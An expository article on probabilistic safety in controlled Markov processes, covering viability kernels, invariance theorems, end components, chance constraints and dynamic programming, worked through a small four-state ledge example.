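# Keeping a controlled Markov process inside a safe set: reachability, invariance and learned policies

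## What does it mean to keep a controlled Markov process in a safe set?

A controlled Markov process models a system that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly by choice. At each step, a controller picks an action, and the system moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and that action. When each step also carries a reward or a cost, the model is usually called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Engineers use these models to control machines and networks, and computer scientists use them to check that programs and protocols behave as intended. They are also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to choose by using the rewards that follow them.

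Many such systems have states they should stay out of. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Prandini and colleagues, uses the heating of several rooms as its running example. At most one heater can run at a time, and the controller has to keep every room's temperature within a range despite random disturbances. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, by Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), uses a small power network in which two towns each have their own wind farms and storage and share one large power plant. The controller sets the load on the plant and splits its output between the towns. One of its tasks is to keep both towns' energy levels within limits as wind and demand fluctuate.

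In the heating example, the disturbances follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Under any controller, there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the next disturbance pushes a room's temperature out of its range. No policy can guarantee that the process stays in the safe set, so the useful questions are how likely it is to stay there, for how long, and under which policy. Researchers also use "safe" for at least five different requirements, and a policy can meet one of them and badly fail another.

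### States, actions and policies

Tkachev and colleagues define a controlled Markov process as a set of states, a set of actions, a list of the actions available in each state, and a transition kernel. The kernel gives the probability distribution of the next state for each state x and action u. In a finite model, it is a table of probabilities. In a continuous model, it often comes from an equation of the form "next state = F(x, u, ξ)", where ξ is random noise, independent from one step to the next.

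A policy is the rule by which the controller picks actions. In general, the choice may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and the controller may make it at random. Under a Markov policy, the choice depends only on the current state and the time. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every time. A deterministic policy involves no random draw.

Choosing actions at random cannot raise the maximum probability of staying in the safe set, as *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) points out. If the controller tosses a coin between two actions, the probability of safety is a weighted average of the probabilities under each action, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. Randomising can help when the controller must optimise performance while keeping the probability of a safe trajectory above a set level, which is the problem *Computing Optimal Joint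 Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) considers. The best policy there can be a mixture of two deterministic ones, and it needs one extra bit of memory to record whether the trajectory has been safe so far.

### The ledge example

A process with four states can illustrate most of these ideas. In this example, a walker is on flat ground, on a slope, on a ledge, or has fallen.

| State | Action | Next state |
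|---|---|---|
| Flat | stay | flat |
| Flat | go | slope |
| Slope | return | flat with probability 0.9, ledge with probability 0.1 |
| Slope | push on | ledge |
| Ledge | any | slope or fallen, with probability 0.5 each |
| Fallen | any | fallen |

The safe set is the set of states in which the process must remain. Here, those states are flat, slope and ledge. The only unsafe state is fallen, which the process cannot leave once it enters.

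The ledge belongs to the safe set, since a walker who stands there has not fallen. But whatever the walker does there, the next state is fallen with probability 0.5. Being in the safe set now therefore doesn't guarantee being in it at the next step. The slope has a milder version of this problem, because even "return" leads to the ledge with probability 0.1.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) notes that a controller that does not know the transition probabilities can tell from the safe set which observed states are safe, but not which actions keep the next state safe. On the ledge, even knowing those probabilities fully would not help, because any mistake came earlier. The next section therefore covers the viability kernel, the largest part of the safe set from which some policy stays safe forever with probability one.

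### Trajectories, exit times and the complement rule

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, … that the process runs through. Given a policy and a starting state, the probability of any finite trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, under the cautious policy, the walker chooses "stay" on flat ground and "return" on the slope. If the walker starts on the slope, the trajectory (slope, ledge, fallen) has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

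The horizon N is the number of steps over which safety matters, and it may be infinite. A horizon of N steps covers N + 1 states because it includes the starting state. The first exit time, τ, is the first time the state is outside the safe set; if that never happens, τ is infinite. The safety probability is the probability that the process stays safe for N steps, meaning that τ is greater than N.

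A safety probability means little unless its horizon is stated. A walker who starts on flat ground takes at least three steps to fall (to the slope, to the ledge, and down), so every policy has a safety probability of one over two steps. Over three steps, a walker who always goes and pushes on has a safety probability of 0.5.

Safety and reachability are complements. Up to time N a trajectory either stays in the safe set or reaches a state outside it, and it cannot do both. So:

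P(the process stays in the safe set up to N) = 1 − P(the process reaches the complement of the safe set by N)

Abate and colleagues derive the rule that the probability of staying safe is one minus the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They label each state 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so the product of the labels along a trajectory is 1 exactly when every state is safe. This product equals one minus the largest value of the opposite label, which is 1 on unsafe states, and averaging over trajectories gives the rule. Tkachev and Abate, in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, treat the two events as duals in the same way, for finite and infinite horizons, so any method for computing reachability also computes safety. Many authors also study the reach-avoid problem, in which the process must reach a target set before it enters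 an unsafe one.

When the policy has not yet been chosen, the highest safety probability equals one minus the *lowest* probability of reaching danger, since the same policy achieves both. On the slope, with two steps to go, "return" leads to a fall with probability 0.05 and "push on" with probability 0.5, so the highest safety probability is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Abate and colleagues call a policy maximally safe if it attains the highest safety probability from every starting state. Such a policy does not always exist, because with infinitely many actions there may always be a better one. They show that it does exist when the set of actions is finite, and they compute it by dynamic programming, working backwards from the horizon.

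### Permanent failure

In the ledge example, no action leads out of the state "fallen", which makes the example easier to handle than many real systems. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) calls such a state absorbing. Because "fallen" is absorbing, the trajectories in it at time N are exactly those that fell at some time up to N, so the probability of being there at time N equals the probability of having failed by time N.

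Under the cautious policy, starting on the slope, the probabilities develop like this:

| Time | Flat | Slope | Ledge | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0525 |

The values in the last column can never decrease from one row to the next. The probability of staying safe for four steps is 1 minus the last entry in the bottom row, or 1 − 0.0525 = 0.9475, so we don't need to know which path the process took.

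A process can leave most unsafe states. A room that gets too cold can warm up again, so checking its temperature at midnight would not reveal that it was too cold at noon. One remedy is to change the model so that the process stops at the first unsafe state it reaches. This does not change the probability of failure, because nothing that happens after the first failure can undo it.

The other remedy is to add a flag to the state. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) starts the flag at 1 if the starting state is safe. At each step, the controller multiplies the flag by 1 if the new state is safe and by 0 if it is not, so after one failure the flag stays at 0. The state and flag together form a controlled Markov process, in which "flag equal to 0" corresponds to "fallen". The average value of the flag at time N is the probability that the whole trajectory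 was safe, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) explains. Unlike stopping the process, adding a flag lets the system keep running after a failure, which matters if later rewards or penalties still count.

### Five requirements called "safe"

The table gives each requirement a short name. A stands for the safe set, ε for a tolerated probability, c for a cost that depends on state and action, and d for a budget.

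| Requirement | What it demands | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sure safety | No possible trajectory leaves the safe set | xₜ ∈ A for every t, on every possible trajectory |
| Almost-sure safety | Trajectories leave with probability zero | P(τ < ∞) = 0 |
| Joint bound | The probability of leaving within N steps is at most ε | P(τ ≤ N) ≤ ε |
| Per-moment bound | At each separate moment the chance of a bad state is at most ε | P(xₜ ∉ A) ≤ ε for each t up to N |
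| Cost budget | The expected total cost is within the budget | E[Σ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d |

Sure safety implies almost-sure safety, which implies the joint bound for every N and every ε. The joint bound implies the per-moment bound with the same N and ε, because a process that is in a bad state at time t has left the safe set by time t. Where the cost budget fits in this order depends on what the costs measure.

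#### Sure and almost-sure safety

In a finite model, a policy that keeps the process safe with probability one also keeps it safe on every possible trajectory. This is because any trajectory that leaves the safe set does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the exit has positive probability too. Doyen and colleagues cite a stronger fact about finite MDPs: if policies can keep the process safe forever with probability arbitrarily close to one, then some single policy keeps it safe on every possible trajectory. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) extends this equivalence to games in which a team faces an opponent and the team members cannot coordinate their random draws.

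This is specific to safety. For reaching a target, "surely" and "almost surely" differ even in the ledge example. From the slope, the cautious walker ends up on flat ground or at the bottom with probability one, but a trajectory that alternates between slope and ledge forever is still possible, with probability zero. With continuous states, the two notions can differ for safety as well. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and only the exact value 0.5 leads out of the safe set, an exit is possible but has probability zero. Papers that work with probabilities usually state the almost-sure version. In *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints* (2012), for example, the aim is a policy under which the process keeps returning to as many states as possible while the probability of moving into a forbidden state is zero.

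#### The joint bound and the per-moment bound

Control theorists call the joint bound a joint chance constraint. It constrains whole trajectories, whereas the per-moment bound constrains the distribution of the state at each time. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) uses per-moment limits. They suit systems made of many copies of the same process. Doyen and colleagues mention molecules, sensors and robots, where what matters is often the share of copies in each state, regardless of any one copy's history.

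A single system can have a low probability of being unsafe at any given moment but a high probability of leaving the safe set at some point. Suppose a machine overheats in any given hour with probability 0.01, independently of the other hours, and then cools down. It always meets a per-moment bound of 0.01, but the chance that it overheats at least once in 100 hours is about 63 percent.

The per-moment and joint bounds are equivalent in two cases. The first is when ε is zero, because the probability that at least one of a series of zero-probability events occurs is also zero. The second is when failure is permanent, as in the ledge example, because the per-moment bound at time N then covers every earlier failure. In that example, the cautious policy starting on the slope meets both bounds at ε = 0.05 for three steps but fails both at four.

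In other cases, Boole's inequality can be used to derive a joint bound from per-step bounds, because the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If the process starts in the safe set and has at most an ε/N chance of being outside it at each of N steps, the chance that it is outside at any of those steps is at most ε. Cordiano and colleagues note that this approach can be conservative, meaning that it can rule out policies that are safe enough.

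They also describe a conditional form of the per-moment bound, which limits the risk of the next state given the present one and is often much stricter. Under the cautious policy, a walker on the slope at time 0 has a 0.05 chance of being in "fallen" at time 2, but this rises to 0.5 if the walker has reached the ledge at time 1.

#### The cost budget

An MDP with a limit on expected total cost is a constrained MDP, and a later section covers methods for solving one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and reports that limiting expected total cost is among the most popular ways to express safety in reinforcement learning. The survey attributes this popularity to the constraint having the same mathematical form as the reward, so familiar algorithms need little change.

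Whether a budget protects the safe set depends on the costs. If each unsafe moment has a cost of 1 and each safe moment has a cost of 0, the expected total is the expected number of unsafe moments, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality to show that a budget of ε on this total implies the joint bound at the same ε. However, a policy can meet the joint bound and still exceed the budget. Over ten steps from the slope, the cautious walker falls with probability 0.053, but its expected total is 0.47 because a fallen walker incurs a cost at every later step. A budget of 0.06 would therefore rule out this policy, even though it meets a joint bound of 0.06.

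Discounting weakens the protection because late failures add little to the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a walker who is certain to fall at step 40 has an expected discounted total of only about 0.15, so a small budget no longer ensures a small chance of failure.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that, with a suitable cost, a budget can imply a bound on the probability of failure, but the two are equivalent only if the state includes a record of past failures. Cordiano and colleagues assign a cost of 1 only at the first unsafe moment. The expected cost at time t is then the probability that the first exit happens at t, and these probabilities sum to the probability of ever leaving the safe set. For the cautious walker, the terms are 0.05 at time 2 and 0.0025 at time 4, which add up to the 0.0525 in the table above. *Joint Chance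 Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) also turns a joint bound over a finite horizon into a constrained MDP by enlarging the state.

With other kinds of cost, such as wear or damage, the budget limits the average over trajectories but not the total in any one of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, which gives a damage of 5 in every episode. If only the *expected* damage may not exceed 5, the paper's best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average damage is still 5, but one episode in six has no damage and about one in three has more than 5.

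## From which states can safety be kept with certainty?

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy keeps the process in the safe set forever with probability one. In the ledge example, the kernel excludes the ledge but includes flat ground, because the walker can always choose "stay" there. Outside the kernel, the controller can reduce the risk of failure but cannot remove it.

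### Systems without chance

The idea comes from the study of systems without randomness. One example is a car that is driving towards a wall and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed at which the car has not hit the wall. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is only 30 metres away, it is still in the safe set but certain to crash. The viability kernel contains the combinations from which the car can still stop in time, namely those where the speed squared is at most 10 times the distance. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls everything outside the kernel the unviability kernel.

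In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a way to tell whether a system can stay in a set by looking only at its velocity. Other mathematicians rediscovered his theorem at least fourteen times by 1968, according to the opening chapter of Jean-Pierre Aubin's book *Viability Theory*, *Viability Theorems for Ordinary and Stochastic Differential Equations*. The theorem concerns a differential equation x′ = f(x), where f(x) is the velocity at state x. It relies on a set of permitted directions at each point, the contingent cone. A direction v belongs to the contingent cone of a set K at the point x if

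lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of distance(x + hv, K) / h = 0

This means that arbitrarily short steps in direction v end in K or at a distance from K that is tiny compared with the step. At a point in the interior of K, every direction qualifies. At a point on a smooth edge, only directions pointing inwards or along the edge qualify.

Nagumo's theorem says that, for a closed set K and a continuous f, the following two statements are equivalent:

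- From every starting point in K, some solution stays in K for at least a while.
- At every point of K, the velocity f(x) lies in the contingent cone.

If the velocity also grows no faster than linearly with the size of x, the solution can stay in K forever.

A set has what Aubin calls the viability property if, from each starting point in the set, at least one solution stays in it. It has the invariance property if all solutions that start in the set stay in it. For the equation x′ = √|x|, the set of numbers up to and including 0 has the first property but not the second. Several solutions start at 0. One remains at 0, while another, x = t²/4, leaves the set.

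A controlled system usually has many solutions from each starting point, one for each choice of control. To show that a set is controlled invariant, we need a control at each point of its edge whose velocity lies in the contingent cone, and the available velocities must satisfy some regularity conditions. The car's safe set fails this test because when the car touches the wall at positive speed, its velocity points out of the set under any control. The kernel passes the test, and on its curved edge full braking moves the car exactly along the edge, while anything weaker takes it outside.

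### Noise in continuous time

Aubin and Da Prato (1990), in *Stochastic viability and invariance*, extended the theorem to systems with noise. They consider the equation dξ = f(ξ)dt + g(ξ)dW, in which W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate periods are independent. The function f gives the steady drift, and g gives the direction and strength of the noise. For a closed convex set, they prove that the process can stay in the set with probability one exactly when f and g together satisfy a stochastic version of the tangency condition. For the unit ball, this version requires two things at every point x on the surface:

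⟨x, g(x)⟩ = 0 and ⟨x, f(x)⟩ + ½‖g(x)‖² ≤ 0

The first condition is that the noise must not act across the surface. Over a short time h, Brownian motion moves the state by roughly √h, whereas drift moves it only by an amount proportional to h, so no drift could compensate for any noise that pointed outwards.

The second condition accounts for the ball's curvature. A random step along the surface follows a straight line while the surface curves away, so even noise in that direction pushes the state outwards a little. The drift has to pull it back by at least as much. For example, suppose the noise on a disc pushes the state around the circle with strength σ and the drift is −cx, towards the centre. The process can stay in the disc if c is at least σ²/2.

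*Almost sure stability of controlled degenerate diffusions* uses a later theorem of this type, which allows for a controller and applies to any closed set, convex or not. The theorem's condition uses vectors perpendicular to the set's edge and matrices that describe its curvature. "Degenerate" means that the noise may vanish in some directions, as the ball example suggests it must at the surface.

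### Removing states round by round

In discrete time, the state jumps from one place to another, so a test based on velocity is of no use. What matters is where the next state can land. This leads to a simple algorithm. Start with the whole safe set A. In each round, remove every state that has no action keeping the next state in the remaining set with probability one. In symbols:

R₀ = A

Rₖ₊₁ = {x in Rₖ : for some action u, P(next state in Rₖ | x, u) = 1}

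The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing. In the ledge example, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Remaining set before the round | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flat, slope, ledge | ledge | Every action can lead to "fallen" |
| 2 | flat, slope | slope | Both actions can lead to the ledge |
| 3 | flat | none | "Stay" leads only to flat |

Flat is the only state that remains. The slope is excluded even though the cautious policy keeps a walker who starts there safe forever with probability about 0.947.

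In a finite model, the algorithm always stops, because each round except the last removes at least one state.

The final set is controlled invariant. The last round removed nothing, so each state in the set has an action that leads only to states in the same set. A policy that always picks such an action keeps the process in the set forever.

The set of states that remain after every round is also the largest controlled invariant subset of A. Let C be any other controlled invariant subset of A. C lies within R₀ = A. If C lies within Rₖ, then each state of C has an action that keeps the next state in C, and therefore in Rₖ, so round k + 1 removes no state of C. By induction, C lies within every Rₖ, and therefore within the set that remains.

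Allowing policies to use memory or random choices does not add any states to the final set. Let V be the set of all states from which some policy, of any kind, stays safe forever with probability one. From a state in V, such a policy must start with an action that leads only to states in V, because a positive probability of leaving V would create a positive risk of failure. V is therefore controlled invariant, and by the previous argument it lies within the final set.

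Rₖ, the set left after round k, contains exactly the states from which some policy is certain to stay safe for k steps. The ledge drops out in round 1 because the walker can fall within one step whatever the policy, and the slope drops out in round 2 because the walker can fall within two.

Li, Guo and Guo (2023), in *On reachability of Markov decision processes*, describe the same procedure in terms of the states it removes. They begin with the failure states and repeatedly add every state whose actions all have a positive probability of leading to the states collected so far. With n safe states and at most m actions in each, their method needs at most mn(n + 1)/2 checks, or 12 in the ledge example. They also prove that if no safe states are left at the end, failure is certain under every policy. From every state, the process then has at least a fixed positive probability of failing within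 a fixed number of steps. This risk recurs for as long as the process continues without failing, so it eventually fails.

Removing the action "stay" from the ledge example shows this. The algorithm then also removes flat in round 3. A walker who always chooses "return" has a 0.05 chance of falling after each visit to the slope, and otherwise is back on the slope two steps later. Starting on the slope, the walker falls after 40 steps on average, and the probability of never falling is zero.

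### Only possible transitions matter

The algorithm checks whether an action keeps the next state in the remaining set with probability one. In a finite model, this holds exactly when every possible next state is in that set, so the sizes of the positive probabilities don't matter.

If "return" slipped onto the ledge once in a million attempts instead of once in ten, the kernel would still contain only flat. If "return" never slipped, the kernel would contain both flat and slope. The algorithm would remove the ledge in the first round but keep the slope, because "return" would lead only to flat.

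To compute the kernel, an engineer therefore needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their exact probabilities. Missing a single transition can make the computed kernel too large, while including one that almost never happens can remove states that are safe in practice. If the list of transitions is correct, the algorithm also yields a list of actions that keep the process in the kernel. Researchers use these lists of actions to build shields, which block all other actions while an agent is learning.

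### End components

Researchers in model checking, the automated verification of system models, use a closely related concept. An end component is a set of states together with a set of actions that meets two conditions:

- Each state has at least one of these actions, and they lead only to states in the set.
- The process can get from any state in the set to any other by using only these actions.

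*Of Cores* (2019) intuitively describes an end component as a set of states where some strategy can keep every possible path. The formal definition, like the removal algorithm, depends only on which next states are possible.

The ledge example has two end components, the state "flat" with the action "stay" and the state "fallen". Since "fallen" is unsafe, an end component need not be safe. An end component whose states are all safe belongs to the viability kernel.

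The kernel can also contain states that are in no end component. Suppose we add a car park to the example. The only path from it leads to flat ground, and no path leads back. The car park is in the kernel because a walker who starts there can go to flat ground and stay, but it is in no end component because the walker cannot return to it.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a lemma that, under any policy, the process ends up in an end component with probability one. So the kernel is also the set of states from which some policy, with probability one, takes the process to a safe end component without leaving the safe set on the way. If the safe set contains no end component, the kernel is empty.

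Algorithms usually look for maximal end components, which are those not contained in a larger end component. Every MDP has a unique collection of them, and each state belongs to at most one (*INTERLEAVE*, 2025). The kernel can be found by examining each transition only once, but finding maximal end components takes more work. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) reports that no linear-time algorithm was known for this task and that the best bound at the time was the smaller of n² and m^1.5, for n states and m transitions. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) presents a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is close to linear in m.

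### Returning to as many safe states as possible

Some systems, such as patrol robots, must stay safe while also returning repeatedly to as many places as they safely can. A state is recurrent under a policy if a process that starts there returns with probability one. *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints* shows how to find the largest set of states that a single policy can make both safe and recurrent. These are the states that belong to safe end components.

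The method is a convex programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. Its unknowns are the numbers f(x, u), the share of time that the process spends in state x taking action u in the long run. They are non-negative and add up to one. The programme is:

maximise −Σ f(x, u) ln f(x, u)

subject to Σᵤ f(y, u) = Σₓ,ᵤ P(y | x, u) f(x, u) for every state y,

and f(x, u) = 0 for every unsafe state x and every action u

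The first constraint requires the process to enter each state as often as it occupies it. The second rules out unsafe states. The objective is to maximise the entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even.

Maximising entropy works because the solution gives a positive share to every state that can have one. Suppose it gave some state a share of zero while another permitted distribution gave that state a positive share. Mixing in a small fraction ε of the other distribution would raise the entropy by an amount proportional to ε ln(1/ε), while any loss from the remaining terms would be at most proportional to ε. For small enough ε, the gain would exceed the loss, so the mixture would have higher entropy than the supposed maximum, which is a contradiction. The resulting policy chooses action u in state x with probability f(x, u) divided by the total share of x.

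In the ledge example, the solution puts all the weight on "flat, stay". If "return" never slipped, the solution would put a third each on "flat, stay", "flat, go" and "slope, return". The resulting policy would choose "stay" or "go" with equal probability on flat ground and always choose "return" on the slope.

The paper's example has eight states, two actions and one forbidden state, number 4. The programme finds that the states in two separate groups, {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8}, can be safe and recurrent. State 6 fails because both of its actions can lead to state 4. Recurrence requires more than safety. One of state 3's actions leads only to states 1, 3 and 8, which are all in the safe recurrent set, but the policy still has to avoid it because the process cannot safely return from state 8 to {1, 2, 3}.

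A graph search for end components would find the same states without using exact probabilities. The convex programme, however, allows a designer to add other requirements, such as a limit on average control effort, and solve everything at once.

### Every disturbance, or probability one?

Control theorists often describe uncertainty without probabilities, by specifying which disturbances might occur and asking for a policy that copes with all of them. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, took this approach to designing feedback that guarantees the state will lie in a specified region. This is robust safety, which corresponds to the requirement of sure safety.

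*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) compares robust safety with safety with probability one. In the paper, a scenario is a full sequence of disturbances. If there are countably many scenarios and each has positive probability, the two requirements can be met from the same starting states, for the same reason that sure and almost-sure safety agree in finite models.

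With continuous disturbances, this argument fails because each scenario usually has probability zero. The two requirements are still equivalent for the next step if the remaining set is closed and the next state depends continuously on the disturbance. If one possible disturbance then leads out of the set, so do all sufficiently similar ones, and together they have positive probability. A disturbance counts as possible here if the noise has a positive probability of falling within any given distance of it, however small. The requirements can differ when the set is missing a single point or the next state jumps as the disturbance varies.

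A similar link exists in continuous time. Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues (2007), in *Another proof for the equivalence between invariance of closed sets*, give a short proof of a result by Da Prato and Frankowska. Under minimal assumptions, a closed set is invariant for a stochastic control system exactly when it is invariant for an associated deterministic one. The deterministic system replaces the noise with an arbitrary input and adds a correction to the drift. In the disc example above, the corrected drift is −cx + ½σ²x, which does not point outwards as long as c is at least σ²/2, the same condition as before.

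Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, asked when feedback can hold an uncertain system in a region for all time, and how the set of states from which it can do so for n steps changes as n grows. In an infinite model, the limit of these sets can include states from which safety cannot be kept forever. Suppose a state has infinitely many actions, and action n keeps the process safe for exactly n steps and then causes a failure. For any finite horizon, some action is good enough, so the removal algorithm never removes the state, yet no action keeps the process safe forever. This cannot happen if the safe set and the set of actions are closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous.

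### Why normal noise leaves nothing

Suppose the next state is F(x, u) + w, where the noise w has a normal distribution and acts in every direction. Whatever the controller does, the next state then has a positive probability of landing in any region of positive volume, including the region outside a bounded safe set. The removal algorithm therefore discards every state in the first round, so the kernel is empty.

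How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. Suppose the safe set runs from −1 to 1, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the controller can aim for 0 at every step. The process then leaves only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations, about once in 1.7 million steps, but it will eventually leave with probability one.

One way to recover a guarantee is to assume that the noise is bounded. For example, suppose a system in state x moves to 1.5x + u + w, where the control u is between −1 and 1, the noise w is between −b and b, and the safe set runs from −3 to 3. An interval from −c to c is controlled invariant if it meets two conditions. At the edge, the strongest correction must keep the state inside the interval despite the worst noise, so 1.5c − 1 + b ≤ c, which means c ≤ 2(1 − b). The interval must also be wide enough that noise cannot push the state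 out from the centre, so c ≥ b.

The largest such interval for b = 0.3 runs from −1.4 to 1.4. Each round of the removal algorithm removes a third of the remaining excess, so the upper end falls from 3 to 2.47, 2.11 and 1.87 but never reaches 1.4. Stopping after any finite number of rounds therefore gives a set that is too large.

If the real noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the choice of b involves a trade-off:

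| Assumed limit b | Largest controlled invariant interval | Probability that the noise respects the limit for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.4 to 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.99994 |
| 0.7 | none | about 1 |

The guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed limit. Raising that limit makes the guarantee more reliable but shrinks the set of states it covers, until the set is empty.

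The alternative is to keep the noise as it is and accept a probability of safety below one. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* takes this approach for both finite and infinite horizons, although only a finite horizon is useful for a bounded set under normal noise. Doyen and De Lara define the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β as the set of states from which some policy keeps the system safe up to the horizon with probability at least β.

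In Doyen and De Lara's example, the safe positions are −1, 0 and 1. The controller must move one step left or right each time, and a disturbance can add another step left or right, each with probability 0.01. No position is safe with certainty, because both moves from 0 can lead out and the other two positions can lead to 0. The paper gives about 67 percent as the highest probability of staying safe for 40 steps from 0. This appears to be a mistake, because its recursion leaves the process at 0 when there is no disturbance, even though both actions move it. With the stated dynamics, the probability is about 82 percent, so the kernel contains all three positions at a confidence level of 0.8 and none at 0.9.

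## What is the highest probability of staying safe for a fixed time?

When no policy can rule out failure, a designer can look for the policy that makes failure least likely over a fixed number of steps. Trying every policy is infeasible even in tiny models. In the ledge example, the walker has two choices on flat ground and two on the slope, which makes four possible rules for each step. Over 60 steps, that gives 4⁶⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁶) deterministic Markov policies.

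Amin, Abate and colleagues showed in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that dynamic programming avoids this search. Abate and colleagues developed the full theory in 2008. The method works backwards from the horizon one step at a time. For the same 60 steps, it needs only 300 small calculations, one for each action in each safe state at each step.

### Working backwards from the horizon

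Let I(x) be the label from the first section, which is 1 if state x is safe and 0 if it is not. The safety probability is the average of the product of these labels along a trajectory:

P(safe for N steps) = E[I(x₀) × I(x₁) × … × I(x_N)]

Most dynamic programming adds up rewards over time, so a good step can make up for a bad one. This problem multiplies the labels instead, so a single unsafe state makes the product zero.

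Now let Vₖ(x) be the highest probability of staying safe from time k to time N, given that the state at time k is x. Abate and colleagues compute it with this recursion:

V_N(x) = I(x)

Vₖ(x) = I(x) × sup over actions u of E[Vₖ₊₁(next state) | x, u]

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that no action's value exceeds, and it equals the maximum whenever a best action exists. At the horizon, the value depends only on whether the present state is safe. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of states whose values we already know, so we average those values for each action and keep the highest average. An unsafe state always has value 0 because the process has already failed. After N rounds, V₀(x) is the highest probability of staying safe from x, and the best actions from each round form a maximally safe policy.

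The ledge example gives these values:

| Steps to go | Flat | Slope | Ledge | Best action on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none needed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | either |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | return |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.475 | return |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9475 | 0.475 | return |

For example, on the slope with four steps to go, "return" has the value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.9475, while "push on" has the value 0.475. The cautious policy stays safe with probability 0.9475, so no other policy does better over four steps.

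A second recursion computes the lowest probability of failure, Wₖ(x). It gives unsafe states the value 1 and looks for the smallest average, or more precisely the infimum (inf), the largest number that no action falls below:

W_N(x) = 1 − I(x)

Wₖ(x) = 1 − I(x) + I(x) × inf over actions u of E[Wₖ₊₁(next state) | x, u]

The two values add up to one in every state and at every time, so computing either function is enough. This is true at the horizon. If it is true at time k + 1, the average of Wₖ₊₁ under any action is one minus the average of Vₖ₊₁, so the action with the lowest risk of failure also has the highest chance of safety, and Wₖ = 1 − Vₖ. With four steps to go on the slope, W is 0.1 × 0.525 = 0.0525.

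Replacing the supremum in the first recursion with an infimum gives the lowest safety probability that any policy can produce. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) considers both the highest and lowest probabilities. Over four steps from the slope, the lowest probability is 0.25, which results from the walker always pushing on. Depending on the policy, the safety probability can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.9475.

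### Why no other policy does better

The recursion optimizes over one action at a time. A policy may also use memory and random choices, but these don't raise the highest probability of staying safe, which can be shown by induction backwards from the horizon. The induction hypothesis is that no policy of any kind, starting from state y at time k + 1, can stay safe with probability above Vₖ₊₁(y). This holds at the horizon because no actions remain to be chosen.

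If a policy picks action u in a safe state x at time k, its probability of staying safe is at most the average of Vₖ₊₁ over the next state. By the coin-toss argument in the first section, picking u at random can't beat the best single action, so no policy can do better than Vₖ(x). Memory doesn't help because two histories that end in the same state give the same distribution of next states for each action.

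A policy that takes the best action at every step reaches this limit exactly. It is Markov and deterministic, and the same policy is best from every starting state.

### When a best policy exists

The last step of the argument assumes that a best action exists, which is always true with finitely many actions but can fail with infinitely many.

Suppose the walker on the ledge can pull on a rope with any force u from 0 to 1. If u is below 1, the walker reaches the slope with probability u and otherwise falls. If u is exactly 1, the rope snaps and the walker falls. With one step to go, the supremum of the probability of staying safe is 1, but no force achieves it.

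Abate and colleagues give a condition that excludes such cases. For every safe state, every time k and every number λ, the set of actions under which the average of Vₖ₊₁ is at least λ must be compact. For actions described by a list of numbers, compact means closed and bounded. The rope example violates this condition because the forces that give at least a 0.5 chance of safety run from 0.5 up to but not including 1, so the set is not closed. When the condition holds, the sets shrink as λ rises towards the supremum but remain non-empty and compact, so they all share at least one point, which is a best action.

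Even when no best action exists, the same authors prove that for any positive ε, some Markov policy comes within ε of the highest safety probability from every starting state.

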